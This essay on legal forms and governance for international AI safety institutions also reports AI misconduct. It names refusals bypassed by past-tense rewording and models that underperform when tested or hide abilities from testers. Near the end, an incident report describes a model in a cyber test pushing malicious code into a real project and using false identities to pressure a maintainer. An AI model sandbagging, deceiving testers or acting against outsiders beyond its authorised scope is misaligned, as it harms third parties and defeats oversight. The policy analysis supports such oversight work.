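# Legal forms and governance rules for international AI safety research institutions

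## What would a joint AI safety institution do?

A joint AI safety institution is a body through which several states together study and test advanced artificial intelligence and fund the people and machines needed to do so. Governments have so far done most of this work separately. The United Kingdom set up a national institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Some national institutes compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). In July 2026, a group of states signed a treaty establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai.

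A joint AI safety institution would study frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The same general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code, analyse images and do much else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make these models. They run very large datasets through a network of simple connected units and adjust the strength of the connections, stored as billions or trillions of numbers, until the outputs improve. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour as a set of rules, developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and researchers often cannot trace why a particular input led to a particular output.

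Models therefore need evaluation, which is structured testing of what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. A tester might have a model try to break into a practice computer network, or reword a forbidden request in many ways to see whether the model still refuses. Researchers got past some models' refusals just by putting the request in the past tense. Safety research is broader and slower. It covers why models behave as they do, how to train them to behave as intended, and how to build better tests.

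Better tests are important because the present ones are weak. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results obtained before release do not reliably predict what happens in use. In experiments, models have underperformed when being tested, and they now more often distinguish tests from real use. An institution that only ran today's tests would produce results that nobody could fully interpret. This is one reason to keep research and testing near each other, even if they need different rules, as discussed below.

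### Why share the work?

The obvious reason to do safety research jointly is money. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A safety institution can be useful without training a frontier model, so it would not need that much money. But much of the research consists of training models in slightly different ways and comparing them, and at these prices independent researchers cannot afford to repeat what the companies do.

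Governments also compete with companies for the same few specialists, and pay less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with drawing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries. They call technical staff its most critical asset and say it must avoid overstretching them. If the British institute has to ration its staff, a small country starting from nothing will struggle to assemble a team at all.

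Of the notable AI models produced in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce. Almost every other state uses, and may be harmed by, models built abroad under another country's law.

The argument from distrust is more interesting, and I think less straightforward than it looks

A company that tests its own product knows things that outsiders do not, but it has commercial reasons to keep them private and to release the product quickly. Testing by one government solves part of that problem, but the tester can depend heavily on the goodwill of companies and of the government under which they operate. The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their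 own reviews. Access came back after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount.

A joint institution would have fared better only under certain conditions. Ten states without a frontier developer among them have no more legal hold over an American company than one state has. They might have more bargaining power, since together they make up a larger market, and governments outside the group might find their results easier to believe. Sharing the work also lowers its cost. The institution's position would be fundamentally different if the United States were a member and had accepted a duty to let it test, because access depends on which states join and what they promise.

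International coordination also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues note that it constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiment and can mean long negotiations between governments that want different things. Such delays are a serious problem when the best AI systems improve from month to month.

### Four functions

"AI safety institution" can mean at least four things: a research laboratory, a testing service, a computing centre or a grant fund. They differ in what they buy, what they hold and what they can publish, so a rule that suits one can severely hinder another.

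Long-term research looks most like ordinary science. Researchers have found that filtering a model's training data can keep it from acquiring dangerous knowledge, such as how to create biological threats. To test whether this still works in much larger models, a joint laboratory would have to train models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and then spend months trying to teach the filtered model the missing knowledge. It would need to pay for computing time and several years of salaries. It would hold both models, including the dangerous unfiltered one, and a catalogue of the removed material. It could publish the method and the result, but not the catalogue. Such work needs funding that continues after elections and scientists who are free to report that a method failed.

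Testing is done on a shorter timescale. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which the developer keeps on its own computers. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A joint institution running similar tests would buy specialist labour, access to closed models and computers cut off from the internet. It would hold the test tasks and have to keep some of them secret, because scores become misleadingly high once the questions get into a model's training data. It could publish the size of the gap without publishing the attacks.

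Testing before release is harder still, because the tester holds a company's unreleased product, sometimes in the last weeks before launch, and may learn of a flaw that criminals would pay for. A council of member states that meets twice a year cannot supervise this case by case. The institution needs standing rules on who may see what, and on whether a company or a member government can stop it from publishing unfavorable results.

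A computing centre involves more property than either. Europe already has such machines. LUMI, for example, a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, belongs to an EU body and serves researchers from many countries. An AI safety version would buy chips, a building, electricity and operators. It would own the hardware and, more awkwardly, hold its users' data and models. It would publish its rules for allocating machine time and a record of who received it. Disputes would concern purchasing, whose firms win the contracts, and what a departing member may claim of a machine that can't be divided.

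Funding outside researchers requires the least institutional structure. The British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the institute later announced its first 60 grants and a further £12 million. Each grant is worth up to £1 million. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the projects span eight countries and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Canadian and Australian public bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft and several charities also back the fund. A fund like this pays for researchers' time, holds contributions and grant agreements, and publishes its awards and their conditions.

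The Alignment Project also shows why it is difficult for one institution to both fund research and test models. A company that helps pay for dozens of academic projects has limited influence over any one finding, provided that somebody else picks the projects. Its influence would be a greater concern if it paid for tests of its own models. Founders who want one institution to do both would need to keep the two budgets separate, and probably the staff as well.

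### Neighbouring tasks

People often propose a joint AI safety institution alongside a regulator or an inspectorate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys proposals that borrow from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the body that sets civil aviation standards. These organisations do very different jobs, and many of the scholars in the survey doubt that copying any one of them would work.

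A research institution may supply evidence to a regulator, but a bad test result from it has no legal effect of its own. The regulator makes binding rules and can punish those who break them. Research is still necessary where there is regulation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) discusses a proposed British law that would require companies to submit to evaluation, and points out that compulsory tests are not enough if a model can hide its abilities from its testers.

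Treaty inspection means checking whether states keep the promises they have made to one another. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites on a schedule and at short notice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that they can also verify the design of facilities and take environmental samples in states that have accepted a further agreement, the Additional Protocol. Inspection requires an agreed limit to check against. A research institution can start work without one, even if its members still disagree about what the limits should be.

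Summarising published science is the least demanding of these related activities. The best example in AI is the report by Bengio and colleagues. Over 100 experts worked on it, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. It draws on research published before December 2025. The work required no laboratory or access to secret models, which helps to explain how so many governments could support it. It also meant that the report could include only what others had already found and chosen to disclose.

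### Some legal vocabulary

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. In many countries parliament must approve it, so it takes a long time to secure and is awkward to leave. A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement, usually between governments or agencies, that normally creates no legal duties. Public bodies also sign them with companies. For example, the AI Security Institute has one with Google DeepMind covering joint research.

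Legal personality is a body's capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. An ordinary company has it, but a unit inside a ministry generally does not. The British institute is such a unit, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This works well enough for one country, but if several countries want to buy a building together and have no separate legal person, one member's ministry will have to sign the contract.

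The host state is the country where an institution has its seat or laboratory. Unless it has agreed to special rules, the host decides which foreign scientists receive visas, and its courts can order the institution to produce documents. The choice of host therefore matters almost as much as legal form for an institution that stores other countries' secrets.

### The Paris Declaration

The most recent attempt to organise common testing among governments and companies shows how far political agreement can go without a joint institution. On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 people, many by video, and a group of governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security.

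Official sources differ on the declaration's name and signatories. The Élysée published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch version, posted the next day, lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but includes a note that the text remains open to new endorsements. Late signatures probably explain the difference in states, but they do not explain why the Canadian list includes Sakana AI and the Dutch list does not. Both lists include the same nine other companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face,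 Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia.

The missing signatories matter more. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the day after the meeting, that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Two of the leading American developers therefore support the declaration, but their government does not, which is odd given what the White House had asked of those companies in September.

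The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, tools and methods. They mentioned the Network as one place where this could happen. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing protocols, risk assessments and stress test results.

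The companies' undertakings are weaker. Developers promise to disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models and to build in ways to shut them down. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording lets companies that already admit outside testers carry on as before, and it seems to require no change from companies that admit none. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

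The text published by the Government of the Netherlands does not create an institution. It includes no budget, no secretariat and no consequence for a signatory that does nothing. It also lacks the usual treaty provisions on entry into force, and is a political commitment rather than a legal duty. On incident reporting, the closest it comes to creating a new body is a line about "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

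The repository alone would need someone to rent servers, employ the people who run them, decide which findings are too sensitive to post, and take responsibility if a published test helps an attacker. One government could volunteer to do this, but the repository would then be subject to that government's law and depend on its annual budget. The alternative is to give the job to a body that belongs to the participants jointly.

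### What founders have to decide

Governments that prefer a joint body must first choose its legal form: a treaty organisation, a company under one country's law, an EU structure if the members are European, or a memorandum that leaves the national institutes unchanged. The choice should depend on what they want the body to do. A grant fund can be run from within one member's ministry, as the Alignment Project is, while a computing centre needs an owner.

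Founders must next decide who can join. This particularly affects testing, because companies and their home governments will want to know who the other members are before they hand over an unreleased model. Founders then have to decide how members vote and share costs, including whether a state may contribute chips or staff instead of cash. The largest contributors will usually want more influence, and often contracts for their own firms. Purchasing rules have to account for that pressure, and rules on ownership and publication have to specify who may use a discovery and who may suppress it.

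A member that leaves may take with it a tenth of the budget, the building, or the only legal route to a particular company's models. The remaining members will then need to know what it still owes, what it may keep and whether its scientists can stay. Founders are more tempted to postpone decisions about exit than any others, because raising the subject at the start seems unfriendly.

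## Should AI safety have a laboratory like CERN?

Politicians and researchers who want a joint AI institution often ask for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that twelve European states founded in 1954. In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council in which countries would pool their resources as they do at CERN. The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. It can mean a European rival to OpenAI, a safety laboratory, a large computing centre, or a single project in which today's competitors build the most powerful models together, and each of these needs a different legal form.

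Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems to have something like the single project in mind. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other company agreed to one. He replied "I think so" and said he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they approached artificial general intelligence, according to an extract in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the mathematician Koukoulopoulos (2026) instead uses the CERN label for a response by scientists to AI systems that solve famous research problems.

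### A European blueprint

The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) proposes an institution that would pioneer "the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up applications that benefit society. The institution would study the basic science of reliable AI, scale up promising methods into large models, develop applications such as cybersecurity, and design hardware. Basic science would receive at least 25% of the computing power and staff spending, so up to three-quarters could go towards building and applying models. The plan also calls for the institution to be capable of one day advancing the world's most powerful AI systems. Much of this is a plan for an AI developer, which matters to anyone hoping to use it for a safety institution.

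Research would follow two tracks. On the open track, the institution would work like ARPA, the American defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. It would hire programme directors, give each five to seven years to work on one hard problem, and let them award grants to universities and companies across Europe. Directors would first spend three months defending their plan before independent experts. On the in-house track, permanent teams at a secure site would take on projects that could help an attacker or that need long collaboration, such as training a large model. The split is also politically useful, because countries that do not get the main site could still receive research money.

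A Member Representative Board, with one political representative from each country, would set strategy, appoint the executive director and approve major model releases. Each country's voting power would depend partly on its investment, major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and the Commission might hold a tie-breaking seat. Two boards of independent experts would report to the members. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institution was keeping to its purpose and publish some of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on expanding programmes and releasing models, and check that staff followed the safety rules. Neither board could overrule the member states, and companies would have an advisory role without a vote.

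Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and join only lower-security research. The founders would be EU and European Economic Area countries plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its votes or, in the worst case, its membership.

The institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, national governments and companies would pay most of it up front, and the institution could later earn money by licensing models and renting out spare computers.

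Petropoulos and colleagues list seven requirements that the institution's legal form must satisfy. The institution must be able to pay competitive salaries, take money from the Commission, states and companies, sell products, and share the benefits among public and private contributors. It must also stay under public control, admit non-EU countries as full members and open soon after someone formally proposes it. The Good Lobby, which compared legal models for Petropoulos and colleagues, recommended a Joint Undertaking, an EU body that runs research with states and often companies.

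### Six features of CERN

Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CAIRNE), want something much closer to the original. CAIRNE attributes CERN's success to six features:

1. An international treaty gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. It is independent of industry, of any single country and of bodies such as the Commission, and it takes only public money.
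3. Every member sends both a scientific and a political delegate to the governing body.
4. The treaty secures large and stable funding, which lets projects run for decades.
5. People, money and equipment are in one place.
6. Researchers come from all the member states for a time, then take what they have learned home.

Petropoulos and colleagues depart from most of this list. They would take company money from the start, put only political representatives on the board and spread much of the research across Europe. They also reject a treaty organisation because it takes too long to set up, whereas Hoos and Irgens would accept the delay in return for funding that outlasts an election.

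Each side is right about a different function. A laboratory that needs €25 billion of data centres will struggle to fund them from public budgets alone, and it will need companies anyway if it plans to sell products. But an institution that tests Mistral's models should not depend on Mistral for its budget. The case for using only public money is therefore much stronger for a testing service than for a developer. The case for a single site is weaker for a grant fund than for either, since most of the researchers it funds will work elsewhere.

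### The price of catching up

The blueprint's budget comes from *CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the same think tank. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues calculated there in 2024 that Europe would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026. The chips, buildings, cooling and connections would cost about €24.5 billion. Energy, operations and pay for 3,000 staff would bring the three-year total to €31.5 billion.

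The companies' spending has risen since Petropoulos and colleagues published their plan, when Microsoft had just announced $80 billion for the year. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At those rates, the four companies together would spend the blueprint's €25 billion for data centres, about $28.5 billion at the July 2026 exchange rate, in two weeks.

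The comparison is a little unfair, because the companies' figures include computers that they rent to customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Petropoulos and colleagues also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that the richest developer does not always win, and Juijn and colleagues advise Europe to try neglected research methods instead of copying the Americans. But they also wanted competitive infrastructure, and €25 billion over three years is no longer enough to buy it.

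Europe has since planned to spend a similar sum on AI "gigafactories". In July 2026 the Commission offered €10 billion towards seven of these data centres, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, and said it hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Companies will bid to build them. The Commission has described the gigafactories as akin to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens are right to object, because a gigafactory supplies computing power, while CERN also has a common scientific programme and a council of member states to run it.

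The nearest thing to a joint European laboratory is the far smaller European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which seven European countries launched on 2 December 2026. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents it as a public-private effort to advance "sovereign" European AI research. Governments will supply computing time and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory will be non-profit, but it will work on frontier models to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Safety is not its main purpose, and the private money alone would disqualify it under CAIRNE's criteria.

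### Red lines and inspectors

Some critics think a joint laboratory would address the wrong problem, because AI safety lacks enforcement and political will, and more research will supply neither. Suppose the laboratory found a reliable way to stop models deceiving their testers, but the method made training a third slower. No company would have to use it, and one that feared losing its lead might well refuse. A European laboratory that built its own models would add another competitor, probably two or three generations behind, without restraining the others. Merging the leading companies' work and pausing everything else could make a real difference, but the companies' owners show little sign of agreeing to it. On this view, the laboratories that governments might fund would do little for safety, and ministers would spend years negotiating over sites and budgets instead of limits on AI.

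The critics want states to agree first on red lines, which are things no developer may do, such as releasing a model that gives real help in making a biological weapon. States would then create an inspection body like the IAEA to check compliance. They need not settle every detail beforehand. For example, the EU passed its AI Act before anyone had defined all its technical thresholds, and set up an office to work on them afterwards.

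Support for this approach is growing. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) goes much further, with a draft agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI until development could continue safely, while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

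Inspectors could also count a physical product, advanced AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that one to three companies control many of the steps in making these chips, whereas each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. States could therefore refuse to sell chips to any country without approved regulation. This would give governments a reason to admit inspectors that a research laboratory could not provide.

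An agency of this kind needs a treaty, because states have to consent to inspections on their territory and promise to act on the findings. A Joint Undertaking has no authority over a data centre in Texas, and a company can enter one only with the owner's permission. A laboratory can do good research without the United States and China, but an inspection agency without them would miss most of the developers it was created to watch. Neither country has signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026, which commits its signatories to far less than an inspection treaty would. An inspection agency therefore needs more political will than a laboratory does, which is a disadvantage if political will is the bottleneck.

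Inspectors would also need better tests than today's. The UK's own institute has said that present evaluations cannot certify a system as safe (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). Inspectors can avoid part of this problem by measuring how much computation a developer uses in training. But better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computation, so someone has to keep revising any limit on computation, which takes research.

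Nuclear history also does not support a strict order of red lines first and institution second. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it now helps to enforce. Belfield's own path to an inspection agency begins with frontier evaluations and developing the network of national institutes, followed later by monitoring and trial inspections of data centres. On this path, a testing body is an early stage of the inspection agency, so the choice between them is less stark than either camp suggests.

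Some proposals combine inspection with a laboratory. The Future of Life Institute (2024) suggested that a CERN for AI could centralise the training of frontier models and share them under the agency's supervision. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only a joint laboratory could train a model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so companies would have to hand over training of a kind they have done for years. Scholefield and colleagues prefer to leave development with the companies and have a network of national institutes oversee audits and pause projects if the risks are unacceptable.

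### How AI differs from particle physics

CERN's members own the Large Hadron Collider, and physicists who want to use it must go to them. Companies, however, own the leading AI models. Elliot Jones, writing for Chatham House, expects that a safety laboratory would rarely control the most capable systems and would depend on companies for information about them. The companies could keep their data, designs and engineering methods to themselves unless the law required them to share.

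The Higgs boson, which physicists detected at CERN, has no obvious commercial use and no use as a weapon, whereas AI safety research can produce results with both commercial and military value, such as a method of finding flaws in software. An AI laboratory may therefore have to keep secrets from some of its own members, which makes CERN's tradition of open science hard to copy. Jones adds that most leading developers are in the United States and China, whose rivalry makes it harder to start a new international body than it was after the Second World War.

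AI equipment would also need replacing sooner than CERN's. Thousands of scientists and engineers worked for a decade on the Large Hadron Collider, which has been running since 2008. AI chips last about four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, so a founding treaty that paid for a single data centre would soon leave the members with an obsolete one. They would need to commit to replacing it, or rent one instead. Jones notes that AI is easier in one respect, because an institution can add chips in batches and start work before it has them all.

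### A body that only tests and studies

Several of these objections are weaker if the institution does not try to build frontier models. It then does not have to match Amazon's spending or catch up with anyone. It still needs computers for experiments, but it can rent many of them and leave the owner to deal with them becoming outdated.

Access to models is a bigger problem for a laboratory that only tests them. A developer can study its own models, but a tester may have nothing to test if a company or its government refuses, as the British institute found in September 2026. Jones also warns that safety researchers who move to a separate institution may lose touch with what is happening inside the companies. Long-term research would be less affected, because studying a model's internal workings may not require the newest system, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. A joint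 laboratory could begin that work without anyone's permission, but testing models before release would have to wait for agreements or laws.

Companies could still gain influence over a publicly funded tester, because it would hesitate to offend a company that might withdraw access to its models. Companies would also worry about security, since some tests may require a copy of the model and each copy increases the risk of theft. Critics are right that a tester cannot make anyone obey. But if the 21 countries get the mandatory testing they want, somebody will have to do it, and a body with trained staff and trusted methods would be useful immediately.

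Proposals from middle powers, countries with some influence over AI but far less than the United States or China, support the same conclusion. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match either country alone, but that together they can preserve some technological choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help bring them together. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that they could act as independent evaluators and as neutral parties that verify agreements between others. The foundation offered about $10 million for work on how middle powers can help make AI safe, which is enough to develop proposals but not to run an institution.

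A neutral tester would need a simpler legal form than the European blueprint does, because it would not have to sell products, take company money or share profits. It would still have to pay well, stay under public control, admit countries outside the EU and start quickly. It would also need the legal right to refuse when a court or ministry in the host state demands a company's unreleased model, a requirement that is not on Petropoulos and colleagues' list.

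## What does a treaty organisation offer?

A treaty organisation is a body that states create by treaty. It has its own legal personality and operates mainly under international law. CERN and the IAEA are examples. This form can give an AI safety institution the right to withhold a company's unreleased model from the host state's courts and ministries. But a treaty organisation takes years to set up, and the same protections can leave outsiders harmed by the institution with nobody to sue.

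### How CERN came into being

Founding a treaty organisation takes five steps. Delegates negotiate a text, and their governments sign it. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing shows only that a government intends to join, and each state must then ratify, or formally consent to, the treaty, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. Finally, the organisation makes a host agreement with the country where it will work.

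CERN's founders went through most of these steps twice, first for a small temporary body and then for the permanent one. In 1951, Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, consulted physicists in a personal capacity instead of asking governments to appoint official experts. Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, recalls that delegates therefore had a complete agenda when they first met that December.

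The temporary agreement opened for signature in Geneva on 15 February 1952. It set up a council to plan a laboratory and draft a permanent treaty within 18 months. It needed only five states and $100,000 in contributions to take effect. West Germany, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia signed without requiring ratification. France ratified in April and Sweden on 2 May, and the council met three days later.

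Over the next year the council chose Geneva over sites in Denmark, France and the Netherlands, planned two particle accelerators and negotiated the permanent treaty. Governments signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) in Paris on 1 July 1953. It would take effect once seven states had ratified it, provided that they paid at least 75% of the contributions and that Switzerland, the host, was among them. Without those two conditions, a group of small states could have founded a laboratory with too little money and no site. Britain, which had only been an observer at the temporary council, ratified on 30 December 1953, according to the Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960). The convention took effect on 29 September 1954, fifteen months after the signing.

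CERN also needed local consent. Some local politicians opposed the laboratory, so its supporters in the Geneva government campaigned for it and won a referendum with over 70% of the vote. Article IX of the convention left CERN's legal privileges and its "special relations" with the host state to a separate agreement between them.

A more recent treaty, for the Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO), took longer to enter into force. SKAO has its headquarters in Britain and its radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa. Under the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (2023), those three countries and two other signatories had to ratify before the treaty could take effect. Seven states signed in Rome on 12 March 2019. Verdragenbank's *Convention establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory*, a page in the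 Dutch government's treaty database, shows that the Netherlands ratified within five months but Britain took until December 2020. The convention entered into force on 15 January 2021, 22 months after the signing. Requiring all three hosts to ratify guarantees the organisation its sites, but it also lets the slowest host delay everyone else.

### Independence and protection

A treaty organisation has legal personality in every member state, so it can own equipment in one country and hire staff in another without setting up a company in each. CERN's governing council sets policy, approves programmes and adopts the budget. It also appoints a director-general, who runs the laboratory for a fixed period and acts as its legal representative. This arrangement would suit an AI testing body because the council could set the rules on secrecy and publication, and the director-general could sign an access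 agreement with a developer without waiting for the next council meeting.

Article VI of CERN's convention forbids the director-general and staff to "seek or receive instructions from any government", and the member states promise not to influence them. Staff at the British AI Security Institute have no such protection, because they work for a government department. Such a rule would matter most at an AI institute when a test result embarrassed a company that a member state wanted to protect.

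A rule that staff must serve only the organisation is hard to enforce. An AI institution would probably borrow many of its specialists from national institutes, and they would know that their home institute will decide on their next promotion. SKAO's convention counts borrowed specialists as staff and requires them to act solely in the organisation's interests, but it can't change who employs them afterwards. An AI institution could reduce the problem by keeping borrowed staff off tests of companies from their own country.

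Privileges and immunities protect the organisation itself. CERN's convention leaves them to later agreements with each member and grants only those, "if any", that the parties think necessary. SKAO's founders instead attached a detailed protocol that binds every member:

- Courts may not hear claims against SKAO over its official activities, or seize its property to enforce a judgment, apart from a few exceptions.
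- Officials may not enter its premises without permission, which they can presume only in a fire or similar emergency.
- Its archives are inviolable, wherever they are and whoever holds them.
- Its staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, and members exempt them from some immigration rules.

The rule on archives matters most for an AI testing body. It covers computer data that the organisation holds, including data owned by others, so similar wording should protect a company's unreleased model on the institution's computers. The tax exemption would also help with recruitment, but members can withhold it from their own nationals. Verdragenbank records that Canada and Switzerland have reserved the right to do so.

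These protections have gaps. They bind only states that have joined, so if the United States stayed out, it could order an American company to stop supplying models or to hand over its own copy. SKAO's protocol leaves national import and export rules in force, and under similar wording an AI institution might need a licence to move advanced chips between its sites. Spain has declared that it will apply the protection of premises in accordance with local law. If a host state made a similar declaration about a testing laboratory, companies would want to know which local laws it meant.

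### The difficulty of changing a treaty

Every member must normally accept an amendment to the treaty before it takes effect, so a single parliament busy with an election can delay a change that everybody supports. The original CERN convention provided for a single laboratory with one director. In December 1967 the council recommended amendments that would allow several laboratories, each with its own director-general. They took effect in January 1971, more than three years later.

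Founders can avoid some of this delay by keeping details that may need to change out of the treaty. CERN's council can amend the Financial Protocol, an annex on budgets and accounts, by a two-thirds majority without going back to parliaments. Changes it adopted on 22 December 1970 took effect less than four weeks later. SKAO's council can also revise most of its policies on purchasing, access and intellectual property by a two-thirds vote, although it had to approve the first versions unanimously.

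For an AI institution, the treaty should contain the purpose, the members' basic duties and the protections for outsiders. Rules that the council can change should contain the list of tests, any limit on training computation and any threshold for deciding which models to examine.

### Who paid for the Tin Council?

Separate legal personality protects members from an organisation's debts, as it did when the International Tin Council failed to meet its commitments. The council was a treaty organisation of 23 states and the European Economic Community that tried to keep tin prices steady by buying and selling tin. Banks lent it money and brokers traded with it. On 24 October 1985 it suspended operations with gross commitments of more than £800 million, according to Hansard (1986), the record of proceedings in the British Parliament. Britain offered to pay its share and urged the other members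 to pay theirs, but talks with the creditors broke down.

The banks and brokers sued the member governments. They argued that the council was only a name under which its members traded, or that the members had in effect guaranteed its debts. They also argued that international law made the members liable, and that the council had acted as their agent. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected all of these arguments in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989).

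Lord Templeman, one of the judges, reasoned that a British order of 1972 had given the council the legal capacities of a corporation. This made it a legal person separate from its members, and only the parties to a contract have to pay under it. The creditors could not rely on international law, because British courts enforce treaty obligations only if legislation has made them part of British law. He added that if the creditors had won, they would have claimed the full sum from Britain, the host state, which would then have had to recover the other members' shares through diplomacy.

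The members eventually paid the creditors something. In January 1990 the British government told Parliament that the council had approved a settlement of £182.5 million, of which Britain would contribute up to £31.79 million, or about 17% (Hansard, 1990). The total was less than a quarter of the gross commitments, but this comparison overstates the creditors' losses because some of those commitments were to buy tin that still had value. The creditors had waited more than four years for the payment, which came from a political bargain rather than a court order.

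A treaty can set in advance how members will share an organisation's losses. If CERN dissolves with a deficit, the remaining members must cover it in proportion to their contributions. SKAO's members accept its outstanding debts only up to the contributions they already owe, and anything further needs a unanimous decision. Even CERN's rule is a promise between states, so on Lord Templeman's reasoning a creditor could not enforce it in a British court unless Parliament had made it part of British law.

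### When a test harms an outsider

The Tin Council's creditors had at least chosen to deal with it. A bank that doubts an international body will pay can demand security or charge more interest. Someone accidentally injured by an AI test has no chance to set terms beforehand. An accident of this kind nearly happened in July 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It gave them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, which was common practice. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in 10 of which a model acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept it.

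The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI then told the affected parties and published its account. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged the computers of companies that used the software. AISI is part of the British government, which people can sue for its employees' negligence under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947. The companies would still have had to prove that AISI owed them a duty of care and had breached it. AISI's account would have helped them, because in it AISI admits that nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test and that the institute was too slow to reconsider internet access as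 models improved.

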